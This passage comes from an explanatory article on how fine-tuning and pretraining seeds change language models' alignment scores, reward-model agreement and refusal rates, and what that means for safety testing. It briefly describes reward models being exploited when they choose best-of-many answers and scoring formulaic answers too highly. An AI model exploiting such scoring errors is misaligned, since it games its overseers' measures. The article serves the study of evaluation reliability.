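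In the three mixed cases, the two seeds differed less in their underlying scores than in their significance results. On a ten-point alignment scale, Llama 3.1 70B lost 0.99 points with one seed, which was not statistically significant, and a significant 2.06 with the other. Another model's loss of 1.02 points was significant. All three mixed models moved in the harmful direction with both seeds, so the seed may have changed the size of the effect more than whether it occurred, though a developer who ran only one seed could still have reached the wrong conclusion.

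These two experiments varied only the fine-tuning seed. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) also varied the pretraining seed, in reward models. A reward model learns from human preferences to score answers, and developers use its scores to train other models. The researchers pretrained five models at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion weights. For each of three tasks, they fine-tuned every pretrained model five times, producing 25 reward models per size.

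On ordinary test data, the 25 reward models were about equally accurate, with standard deviations between 0.3 and 1.2 points. They disagreed much more when they were used to choose the best of many answers. On two of the tasks, reward models from different pretraining runs chose a different answer out of 16 more than half the time. The answer that one reward model scored highest also got much lower scores from models with a different pretraining seed than from models with the same seed. Part of its high score therefore came from an error specific to one pretraining run. This gap didn't disappear in the larger models.

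Combining reward models from several pretraining runs made them harder to exploit, and worked better than combining several fine-tunings of one run. It didn't remove errors that all the models shared, such as scoring formulaic answers too highly. Agreement between seeds therefore shows that a behaviour is reproducible, but the behaviour may still be unsafe.

The most direct evidence about refusals comes from the full comparison by Chang and colleagues. They pretrained three models on each of 25 datasets and safety-trained each model twice, with different seeds. Across all the datasets, refusals matched far more closely between two safety-trained versions of the same pretrained model than between models pretrained separately on the same data. The correlation between separate pretraining runs was 0.811 when they used the same data and 0.779 when they used different data. Which requests a model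 wrongly answers thus depends largely on its pretraining run. In a smaller comparison, sharing only the initial weights or only the data order didn't detectably raise the correlation, which fits the results of Yang and Park's crossed runs.

How often a model fails to refuse depends more on the data. The dataset accounted for about 49% of the variance in the overall rate, the pretraining run for 32% and the safety-training seed for 19%, although these shares have wide margins of error. An overall rate is therefore more informative about the next run than a list of the requests that got through.

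### What a test result covers

If a company deploys exactly the model that evaluators tested, the result doesn't have to carry over to a network trained from another seed. The test may still have too few questions or miss an important situation.

A fine-tuned model keeps much of the original model's behaviour, as the refusals of Chang's models show. But two models that pass the same tests can respond differently to further training. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) continued pretraining copies of a partly trained model with a billion weights on different kinds of text, for about 1% as many tokens as the model had already been trained on. After identical instruction training, the copies scored within about a point of each other on refusals and general ability. Further training on general preference data then lowered the refusal rate by 32 points in the copy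 last pretrained on web text, and by 24 points in the copy last pretrained on text about safety. The data caused this difference, not the seed, but a developer who fine-tunes a tested model still needs to repeat the safety tests afterwards.

A new pretraining run is a fresh draw from all the models that the recipe could produce. Suppose that the refusal rate varies between runs with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 4 points. The average of $n$ runs then estimates the recipe's true average with a standard error of

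$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt n}.$$

Roughly two times out of three, an estimate of the average from one run is off by less than about 4 points, and an estimate from four runs by less than about 2. The 95% margins are about twice as large. A single run also gives no information about $\sigma$, the standard deviation across runs, so its evaluators can't know how far off their estimate might be.

Estimating a dataset's average rate of failing to refuse from just one of Chang's models gave a standard error of 3.44 points. Using three models from separate pretraining runs reduced it to 1.99, as the formula predicts. The averages of the 25 datasets had a standard deviation of only 3.5 points. Comparing two datasets using one model from each gave the wrong order 23% of the time.

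Predicting the next run is harder than estimating the average, because the next run has its own deviation from that average. The prediction's standard error is $\sigma\sqrt{1+1/n}$, which is 5.7 points after one run and 4.5 after four. It never falls below $\sigma$, which is 4 points here, so more runs describe the recipe better but can't replace testing the new model.

Averages are also unsuited to detecting a property that only a few runs have. In Yang and Park's experiment, about 5% of runs generalized well. If 5% of runs had a dangerous property instead, a lab that trained four models would miss it about 80% of the time. Even if none of the four models had the property, the lab couldn't rule out, at the usual 95% confidence level, that half of all runs have it.

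### Larger models and the cost of repetition

Most of these experiments used small models, and larger ones may vary less. In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024), Madaan, Singh and colleagues trained ten models with 7 billion weights from different initial weights, using the same data order. The standard deviation across seeds was below one point on 11 of 13 benchmarks, and the two exceptions had fewer than 200 questions each. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports average scores of 54.0, 54.3 and 54.5 for three models with 3 billion weights, each trained from a different seed. The larger models in Fehlauer's comparison also reconverged faster.

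These are mostly averages on familiar kinds of question, where small models also vary little. In the same 3-billion-weight experiment, the effect of an extra training stage on grammar ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points depending on the seed. For refusals, Chang and colleagues found that the correlation between pretraining runs was 0.78 in models with 150 million weights, 0.77 with 300 million and 0.81 with a billion. The correlation therefore rises at most slightly with model size, and even the largest of these models is far smaller than the ones people use every day.

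Testing this at full scale would be expensive. Each of Madaan's runs took about 15,000 GPU-hours, according to Chang and colleagues, and current frontier models need far more. A lab can afford to repeat fine-tuning or safety training much more often than pretraining, and doing so would reveal some of the variation. In Chang's models, however, the pretraining run accounted for more of the variance in refusal rates than the safety-training seed did, and for nearly all of the difference in which requests the models refused.
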